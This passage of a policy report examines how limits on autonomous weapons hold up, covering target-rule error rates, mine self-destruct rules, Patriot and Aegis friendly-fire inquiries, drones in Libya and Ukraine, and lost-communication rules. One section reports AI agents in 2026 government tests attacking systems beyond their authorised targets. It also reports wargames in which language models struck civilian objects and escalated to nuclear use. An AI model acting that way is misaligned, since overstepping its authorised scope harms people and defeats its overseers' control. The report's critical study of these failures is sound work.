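| Small area | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Small area, three radars have left | 0.95 | 0.4 | 30% |
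| Small area, disguise halves the true targets | 1.9 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Small area, disguise plus a looser target rule | 3.8 | 2 | 34% |

The smaller area helped so much because the similar objects outnumbered the radars by 100 to 1, and even a small error rate produces many mistakes when it applies to 400 objects. To get the same result in the large area, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which may take years. Training the software to find the last 5 per cent of radars would hardly help. A cap of four attacks would limit the damage in the large area, but about two of the four would still hit the wrong object.

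The area limit works because people already knew roughly where the radars were and used that knowledge to set the boundary. When the enemy moves the radars, that knowledge goes out of date. If all four radars leave the small area, the drones will still find something to attack in about one search in three, and it will never be a radar. Planners can enlarge the area to follow the radars, but it will then again include other objects that the drones could wrongly attack.

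Disguise instead makes the target rule less effective. In the table, camouflage halves the number of radars the software finds. The squadron may then ask engineers to loosen the rule until the software finds as many as before. In the last row, loosening the rule raises the error rate on other objects from 1 to 5 per cent. The software would then identify 20 false targets for every 3.8 true ones in the large area.

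### A numerical limit inside a mine

Governments have already agreed on a numerical limit that engineers must build into a weapon. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on land mines and booby traps, covers anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Troops cannot easily fence off or collect these mines, so each must destroy itself. The mines must be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of those activated fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

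Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may survive the first 30 days, but only one may still work on day 120. If 100 survive, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them.

The treaty is much vaguer about scattered anti-vehicle mines. These need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and a backup that disables the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. No mine can detect that moment, so somebody has to guess how many days the purpose will last and set the timer before the mine leaves the aircraft.

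The best-documented evidence on how such mines perform comes from before the treaty. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, both anti-tank and anti-personnel. The U.S. General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, later examined the results in *U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War*. According to the report, the Pentagon's mine office said that almost 67,000 tests at a proving ground had left no live mines, and that only one mine in 10,000 failed to self-destruct. At that rate, the war should have left about 12 duds, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 duds there.

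The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable, noting that the contractor claimed to have found 746 RAAM anti-tank mines when American forces had fired only 432. The objection is fair, but leaving out every RAAM still gives 1,231 duds, about 100 times as many as expected. The Army's own 1998 field manual also contradicted the mine office, putting the share of scattered mines that fail to self-destruct at 2 to 5 per cent.

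Even so, the mines may have met the standard that governments later agreed. The 1,977 duds were less than 2 per cent of all the mines used, well under the 10 per cent limit. If each of the other six sectors had held as many, the share would have been nearly 12 per cent, but nobody has comparable figures for those sectors. The total also includes anti-tank mines, which the treaty's limit does not cover.

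The 120-day limit is harder still to check, because it applies only to mines that still work as designed. A dud with a flat battery meets the limit, although it still contains explosive. In one test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but went off when someone picked it up and shook it. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that they had seen what they thought were scattered mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. The limit is therefore narrower than what a government would need if it wanted "no danger to civilians after the fighting".

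Proving grounds also differ from battlefields. Self-destructing mines become less reliable on snow, hillsides, hard surfaces and sand, which is common in Kuwait. Pentagon officials put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would stay active past its set period at 6 in 1 million, according to The Washington Times (2020). By the rule of 3/*n*, 67,000 tests in which no mine stayed active too long can show only that the rate is below about 45 in 1 million, and only for the conditions tested. The officials may have multiplied the failure rate of the self-destruct mechanism by that of the backup, which is valid only if no shared cause, such as extreme heat, tends to damage both.

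The mines' age also makes their reliability uncertain. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* says that the United States last produced these mines in 1997 and that their failure rates are now unpredictable and often unknown. The mines may still be in use. In March 2026 Iranian state media showed what weapons experts identified as American Gator anti-tank mines, although CBS News could not verify the images and the American command declined to comment.

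Despite these faults, the timer is a limit that nobody near the front can easily override. Limits that exist only on paper are much easier to change, as an interim Pentagon policy shows (Department of War, 2025). The policy requires every American mine to self-destruct within 30 days, which is stricter than the treaty in some respects. But it sets no express geographic limits on the mines' use, leaving such restrictions to rules of engagement. It also lets theatre commanders approve the use of mines and notify the secretary afterwards.

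### What numbers leave out

Rules of engagement often let a unit fire at someone who has shown hostile intent, which roughly means signs of an imminent attack. Software needs signs it can measure, such as course, speed and radio silence. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet flew towards the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and did not answer the ship's radio calls. The crew held their fire, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 an airliner also flew towards an American warship, the USS Vincennes, without answering its warnings. The Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

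A rule that used only an aircraft's course and its failure to answer radio calls would have treated the two aircraft alike. If it had allowed fire in time to save the Stark, it would also have allowed fire on the airliner. A better rule would add altitude, speed and the civilian identity code that the airliner was sending. But these are only outward signs of intent, and an attacker who learns the rule can change them without changing the plan. The attacker can fly like an airliner, just as North Vietnamese missile crews learned to leave their radars off until the last moment.

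The ban on excessive civilian harm raises a similar difficulty. Armed forces sometimes use the expected number of civilian deaths to decide who must approve an attack. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president.

Used this way, the number identifies hard cases for a person to decide, but a drone out of contact would have to decide them by the number alone. Suppose the cabinet sets a maximum of five civilian deaths per strike. Destroying a radar that covers the pilots' route may be worth a great deal on the night of a raid and little by morning. The drone would strike at either time if it expected five deaths, but not if it expected six, even if the radar put a hundred lives at risk. Planners could set a different maximum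 for each type of target and each hour, but they would have to guess the value of every radar in advance. Twelve drones making one strike each could also kill 60 civilians while staying within the maximum, which may be far more than the cabinet would tolerate in one night.

Some people object to using the number even if it leads to the right decision. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports the argument that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, so people ought to make it whether or not a machine could do it lawfully. A government could reply that its ministers made the judgement when they chose the number. That reply is reasonable for a single known target, but much weaker when a weapon is searching for targets and might attack any of several hundred objects.

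"Avoid escalation" is the furthest from anything a sensor can detect, because escalation depends on how another government interprets an attack. In the invented case, the cabinet cares about the neighbour's reaction but uses the 20-kilometre strip as a substitute because distance is easy to measure. Other substitutes include lists of forbidden targets, such as leaders' homes or nuclear sites.

These lists need constant revision by people who understand the politics. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that was part of Russia's warning system against nuclear missiles. American officials told Kyiv they were worried about how Moscow might react, while Ukrainian officials considered it a radar that could monitor their own operations. A drone with a list of military radars would have identified it as a valid target and could not have worked out the reason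 for American concern from the radar's signal.

### Directives written in advance

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who worked at an Australian defence research centre, has proposed a way to make more of this judgement before launch. In a book chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, she suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for any autonomous system that will act where nobody can intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

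A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people who know the operation. The team would run the mission many times in simulation, slowing down fast events, such as missile defence, and speeding up slow ones, such as weeks of underwater surveillance, so that people could follow each decision. The team would then write down what the system may do and which conditions trigger each action. During the mission, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive, and keep a record for review.

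Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive, including the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The directive would also state which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does, and it would cover failures to act. In one of her examples, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat with citizens aboard, and someone must have decided beforehand whether it should help them even though this would reveal its position.

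The idea would help a government in the invented case. A minister could read in one document that the strip exists to keep the neighbour out of the war. Planners could then ask what else might draw the neighbour in, a question that a stored map would not prompt, and they might think of the technicians at the radar 30 kilometres from the border.

Devitt admits that patients' directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and nobody can discuss every situation beforehand. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted by their designers and will not change their minds about the agreement.

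Restricting the machine helps, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of facts that matter to a decision. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether civilians are nearby or a ceasefire is in force, can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. No team will examine them all, so the directive needs a default for the situations they miss. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, blocks by default any attack that no rule requires.

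Medicine also has the advantage that a patient's relatives and doctors interpret the directive and can ask what the patient would have wanted, whereas a drone out of contact has only the text. Devitt expects the settings to vary with each commander's attitude to risk. That suits decisions that belong to the commander, but the squadron commander in the invented case would accept more risk near the border than the cabinet would. The cabinet would therefore need to write or approve the clauses that carry its own limits. Australia, whose weapons controls Devitt uses as a case study, has not adopted the idea.

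*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar in computer code. Software would execute rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as clauses reviewed by a legal officer. For certain classes of attack, separate legal checks for several designated officers would all have to allow the use of force, so that no single compromised component could authorise it. The ministry could hold one of those checks, which would stop the squadron from moving the border line by itself. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. It also promises that the commander's judgement will apply to each attack at machine speed, but the code can apply only the parts that somebody has written down.

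### Orders in ordinary words

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, seem to offer a way round this because they can process an instruction such as "do nothing that might bring the neighbour into the war" without anyone first turning it into coordinates. Unlike a list of settings, a model given information about the foreign technicians might infer that killing them would defeat the purpose of the strip, even though the strip did not cover them.

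Researchers are already giving such models larger roles. In *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025), a model that handles both images and text directs a group of uncrewed ground vehicles against opponents. Its designers describe it as a central commander that plans tactics, no longer just an interpreter of instructions. A 2026 paper on military robots, which shares the title *Meaningful Human Command* with Devitt's chapter, is more cautious. It holds that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but can build a working model of the objectives, constraints and commander's intent. In its example, a ground vehicle responds to a situation it was not programmed for by combining actions from a basic set, but it still needs the commander's intent in a form it can process.

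When a model reads the order, someone or something still has to decide how close "near" is, or how likely "might" is. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats such ambiguity as a central obstacle to making AI systems follow rules in ordinary language. American courts have long-established principles for interpreting unclear laws, and agencies can issue more detailed rules, but current methods of training AI have no equivalent. The paper tests two remedies that imitate the legal system, and both showed early promise. One gives the model instructions on how to interpret a rule, and the other rewrites the rule repeatedly until interpretations of it agree more often.

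For a political limit, a government needs every copy of a model to interpret the wording in the same way, and that interpretation has to match what the government meant. Every copy might read "near the border" as ten kilometres when the cabinet meant twenty. The surest way to make the phrase unambiguous is to write "within 20 kilometres", but then the drone is back to following a setting and may again miss the technicians.

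*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides some evidence that models can behave differently in the same role. In 90 simulated crises in three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as the warring sides and chose what to attack. All three chose civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid attacking. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall also gave simulated attacks a casualty value to measure how much civilian harm a model would tolerate. The average value rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them.

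These were general-purpose models, since replaced by newer ones, and they were playing governments in a game, not applying a specific order as a weapon would. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a drone would break a limit. The differences between the models matter more, because a government that gives its orders in words also chooses how they will be interpreted when it chooses a model. Drinkall concludes that picking a model for military use amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The rise in tolerated harm also suggests that, on a long mission, an order that a model applies strictly at first may restrain it less as a crisis gets worse.

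An official can check a numerical setting, such as 20, by opening the file, but testers have to try a model in many situations to see how it applies a sentence. A new version of the model may apply the same sentence differently.

A government could get some of the benefit at less risk by using the model before launch. Staff could give it the cabinet's order and the planned settings, and ask for cases in which an attack would satisfy the settings but defeat the order's purpose. It might identify the technicians. A person would then decide whether to exclude the site, and the drones would carry only the revised map. Staff would be interpreting the order while they could still call the ministry, but this check cannot help with anything that happens after launch.

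If designers also want a model on board, they could let it block attacks but never authorise one that the settings forbid. A misreading by the model would then prevent the squadron from destroying a radar it could lawfully have attacked, but could not by itself send a drone into the strip. The squadron commander might find this frustrating, particularly if the model classified every radar attack as an escalation risk.

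## Whether autonomous weapons have stayed within their limits

Air-defence systems offer the best public evidence about how machines apply limits in war. ARI names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as three American systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human. All three have been in service for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes made with Aegis and Patriot. Evidence about newer weapons in Libya and Ukraine comes mostly from manufacturers, journalists and opposing forces.

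### A British Tornado over Kuwait

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and can shoot down both aircraft and missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the job of Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

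Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft for an identification code and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

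The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), accepted that the battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement. It faulted the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were based on the many such missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The limit was clear enough, since the battery could fire in self-defence only at missiles, but the software described missiles poorly.

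The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit may not have shown the fault. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's isolation rather than its level of automation. With a better picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

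The Tornado would probably have survived too if the Patriot crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the Ministry of Defence.

American investigators put more weight on the transponder. They concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. Both countries agreed that the crew had not broken the rules, so a count of disobeyed orders would omit this case.

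### A US Navy jet over Iraq

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired again. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. He writes that commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

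On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, and its seeker found an F/A-18 flying back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

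The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command, which ran the war. In that account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but their public summary did not explain how. Central Command said it would discipline nobody. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which he thought unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

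According to Central Command, a person decided to fire, but according to Hawley, nobody did. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles when they followed the same aircraft. The radars could have been following a real jet while showing the crews a missile that wasn't there. The Defense Science Board kept its full report secret and warned in its summary that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

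If Hawley is right, the standby order was a sensible limit that failed because its effect depended on a second setting. A minister who asked whether a person had to act before Patriot could fire would correctly have been told yes, but he would not have known that the second setting had changed what that person's action did.

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so in practice this took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Senior commanders could still restrain the system, but only by giving up most of its usefulness.

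People had already relaxed an earlier limit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and it handled ambiguous tracks poorly at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for people to handle step by step. Crews reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but shot none down. Because automatic mode seemed to have worked in the war, the Army came to rely on it while giving crews less training and experience, which Hawley had warned against in a paper he wrote in 1992.

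### How often Patriot was wrong

Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25 per cent. In the additional incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. No one was hurt. Because the Patriot did not fire, this incident seems better left out of its error rate, though it shows how a machine's mistake can lead to a human one.

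The same two shootdowns look very rare if the comparison is with all the friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The formula for the share of false targets explains how both figures can be true. Nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. With 41,000 friendly flights and an error rate of 1 in 20,500, the share of engagements against friendly aircraft is

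2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18%.

Many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to an aircraft within range was higher than 1 in 20,500. But several batteries might detect the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and pointed out that with so many opportunities, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

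The panel judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles but found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted identification system worked very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile Patriot engaged. The panel recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

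More operator control may help less than the panel hoped. The Army general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. *Machine Failing* traces part of the trouble to how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. They didn't find out whether crews could cope with its weaknesses until the basic design was too far along to change.

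### The Vincennes and its radar

Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct information from theirs in July 1988.

After the attack on the USS Stark in 1987, commanders made clear to American captains in the Persian Gulf that they could fire first if an aircraft showed hostile intent. The public version of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) omits most of the other rules, so outsiders can't check them all. *Machine Failing* places the USS Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters when it shot down the airliner.

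The Vincennes carried Aegis, which tracks aircraft by radar and can automate much of an engagement, including firing missiles. That morning the captain, Will Rogers, had to turn a key to fire. His ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft.

A console briefly showed an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew then announced that the airliner was an F-14. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The code on the console may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and the equipment did not move it to follow the airliner.

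Rogers told the task force commander that he meant to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent repeated warnings and got no answer. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. One of his crew then began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, and Rogers fired when it was about nine miles away.

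The ship's data tapes show that the airliner stayed inside its air corridor and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. The officer who passed on reports that it was descending could have checked them on the console in front of him, but did not. The task force commander had approved the attack because the ship's crew had told him the aircraft was an F-14.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still attack and its silence remained unexplained. Both thought Rogers's decision was reasonable given the information he had. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn.

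The system's design made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to work this out during a battle by comparing successive readings.

Aegis may also have confused the crew by changing the airliner's track number. *Machine Failing* describes one reconstruction in which the airliner was originally track 4474. The computer then changed this to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it, and assigned 4474 to an American aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. A crew member who asked about 4474 would then have received information about the wrong aircraft. If so, the data were accurate, but the crew could not easily tell which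 aircraft the data described.

Software that checked the recorded altitude before firing would not have mistaken a climb for a descent, as Arkin would expect. Its other instructions might still have allowed the attack, because nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify a type of aircraft, as Crowe noted.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. The Navy's investigation, described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, found that the ship had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile. The carrier group had been in the Red Sea for only a week. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the group had carried out its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and that the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise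 missiles sooner than the crew expected. As with Patriot in 2003, the mistake happened when a few enemy missiles were in the same airspace as many friendly aircraft.

### What the UN panel reported from Libya

In 2021 many news reports claimed that a drone in Libya had become the first to hunt down people by itself. They relied on a few sentences in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the Security Council's arms embargo on the country.

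The panel wrote that in 2020, when forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli, drones and autonomous weapons hunted down their convoys and troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made quadcopter that explodes on its target, as one of the autonomous weapons. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

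The panel's account of the Kargu-2 describes what the weapon could do more clearly than what it did. The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say whether such an attack killed anyone. It did not report the area, duration or target types that the users had set. STM, which makes the drone, said later in 2021 that a Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had an interest in saying so, since the panel's report linked its product to a breach of the embargo, but the published evidence doesn't disprove its claim.

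The panel did document well that governments had broken one limit, the arms embargo. It called the embargo "totally ineffective" and named Turkey among the states that had violated it. Governments violated it by shipping the weapons, regardless of what the drones did afterwards.

### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine and Russia

Drones in the Ukraine war vary in how much they do without a person. Most commonly, a pilot flies the drone by video, selects a vehicle on the screen and lets software steer for the last part of the flight, when jamming is often worst. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its guidance module takes over for about the last 500 metres. A drone used this way is semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target.

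Other software helps drones navigate without satellite signals, sometimes over much longer distances. It may bring a drone to the right area but does not choose the target.

A few systems reportedly go further. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could find and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself, at ranges of around 12 kilometres, and had already done so on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets using AI, based partly on electronics from captured drones. The electronics can show that the drone had enough computing power to recognise objects, but not how Russian units set it or how often it chose correctly. Both accounts also come from interested parties, since Saker was selling the Scout and the agency was describing an enemy's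 weapon.

Most published performance figures are hit rates. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her figures do not come from a public trial that others could repeat.

Even if the figures are right, they do not measure how often drones break limits. If 75 of 100 drones hit the vehicles their pilots chose, the success rate is 75 per cent whether the other 25 all crashed in a field or 5 of them hit civilian cars. A drone that hits its chosen vehicle inside a forbidden area also counts as a success.

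Direct human control does not guarantee that a weapon stays within its limits. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately killed civilians along the river near Kherson, and that these killings amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots chose each target and could see their victims on video. The limit protecting civilians can fail in this way when commanders order or tolerate the killing. A machine with a built-in ban on attacking civilians would do better only if someone in the same chain of command installed the ban.

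### Why successful restraint leaves few records

When a weapon correctly holds its fire, there is no wreck or victim and usually no inquiry, so the public rarely learns of it. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports one exception. A Central Command spokeswoman said that six Iraqi missiles went unopposed in 2003 because of where Patriot predicted they would land. This became public because a journalist asked how many missiles Patriot had stopped, but nobody published a list of the friendly aircraft that the system had tracked and correctly ignored.

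The missing cases matter because an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of attacks. Suppose two armies each admit to five wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons. If one army made 50 attacks with these weapons and the other made 5,000, their error rates are 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Critics and supporters who know only the number of wrongful attacks can't tell which army's weapons erred more often.

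Armed forces have reasons to keep such figures secret. An enemy who knew which objects a weapon tends to misclassify could make better decoys, and one who knew the weapon's confidence threshold for attacking could keep its forces just below it. Manufacturers also have a reason for secrecy, since they have contracts to protect. Some figures don't exist because nobody visits the places behind enemy lines where drones exploded.

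Official inquiries cover a biased sample of incidents, because they tend to follow the deaths of allies or large numbers of foreign civilians and they depend on surviving evidence. British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from American witnesses. The Vincennes investigators had a second-by-second record from the ship's computers. Without it, the crew's report that the aircraft was descending might have gone uncorrected. A small drone that destroys itself may leave no comparable evidence unless it transmits its data first.

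ARI wants the Pentagon to certify autonomous weapons before it awards contracts, so that the armed forces and Congress have the same evidence about where each system works and where it is likely to fail. Certification would provide error rates from tests, but the tests would have to be realistic. Some of the Navy's Aegis trials took place at ranges where crews could guess the direction and timing of the next mock attack, according to *Machine Failing*. Governments could also require weapons to record each time they assess a target and reject it. Inspectors with security clearance could then calculate error rates without publishing anything useful to an enemy.

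### AI agents outside weapons

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user, have a more public record. In tests during 2026, some of them went beyond what their principals had authorised. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on computer systems outside the permitted targets. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

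The same month, OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report based on The Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon gave up LOCAAS for a similar reason.

These results are more relevant to weapons in which a language model plans the mission or directs other machines than to drones that compare shapes with a stored list. Unlike a general-purpose agent, such a drone cannot invent a new way to reach its goal. For weapons that rely on a language model, the tests show that the model can be told its limits and still act outside them, and that a more capable model may do so more often. The percentages are not error rates for drones, because they depend on the tasks, the instructions and which safeguards the testers removed.

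Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, studied how language models behave as national leaders in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two could differ, which allowed bluffing. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, Payne made some actions more violent than the model had chosen.

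At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated much more in games with a deadline.

Like the models in Drinkall's study, Payne's played governments rather than applying orders. They also faced only a written scenario in which no one could die, and no human players faced the same crises for comparison. The 95 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model in a weapon would disobey an order. The effect of the deadline is more useful to people who test weapons, because the same model behaved cautiously in one version of the game and aggressively in another. Testers who tried it only without a deadline would have approved it without seeing how it behaved under time pressure.

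## What happens to limits when communication fails

A radio link lets a commander recall a weapon, correct its map or pass on a new limit. When the link fails, the weapon does whatever people set it to do in that event, which may be to stop, return, wait or continue under its last orders.

A weapon that stops when it loses contact usually disarms itself and crashes, or destroys itself in the air. This gives the best protection against an attack the government no longer wants. But the force loses the weapon, the wreck may fall on a village, and an enemy with a strong enough jammer can defeat every weapon that behaves this way.

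Returning saves an expensive aircraft, but the aircraft needs fuel for the journey and a way to navigate. The enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well as the link. Enemy observers may also follow the aircraft back to its launch site.

A weapon that waits circles while it tries to regain contact. This keeps the other choices open for a while, but it uses fuel and exposes the weapon to air defences. When the fuel runs low, the weapon still has to stop, return or continue.

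Letting a weapon continue after its communication link fails protects the mission, but the government can no longer change the orders. German submarine captains in the First World War faced the same difficulty with orders they had received in port. A missile that flies on to a bridge carries out a decision a person made before the link failed, whereas a drone that keeps searching for radars may attack one that nobody had found by then.

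American policy once treated these two cases differently. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, if a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits that provision. Part of the rule survives, because the U.S. Department of Defense forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. But a weapon approved as autonomous may keep searching without a link, as long as it can finish within the time and area its commander intended.

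Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a different deletion. The 2012 text had required designers to guard against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official said the Pentagon had removed the phrase "for technical accuracy". The change may matter little, because designers must still protect weapons from outside interference. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. So at that point there was no example of how reviewers would judge a weapon's behaviour without a communications link.

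The next version could restore the missing sentence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out the aim that AI systems respect the chain of command. That aim is broad enough to justify a rule on lost communications but does not require one.

### Why jamming favours weapons that continue

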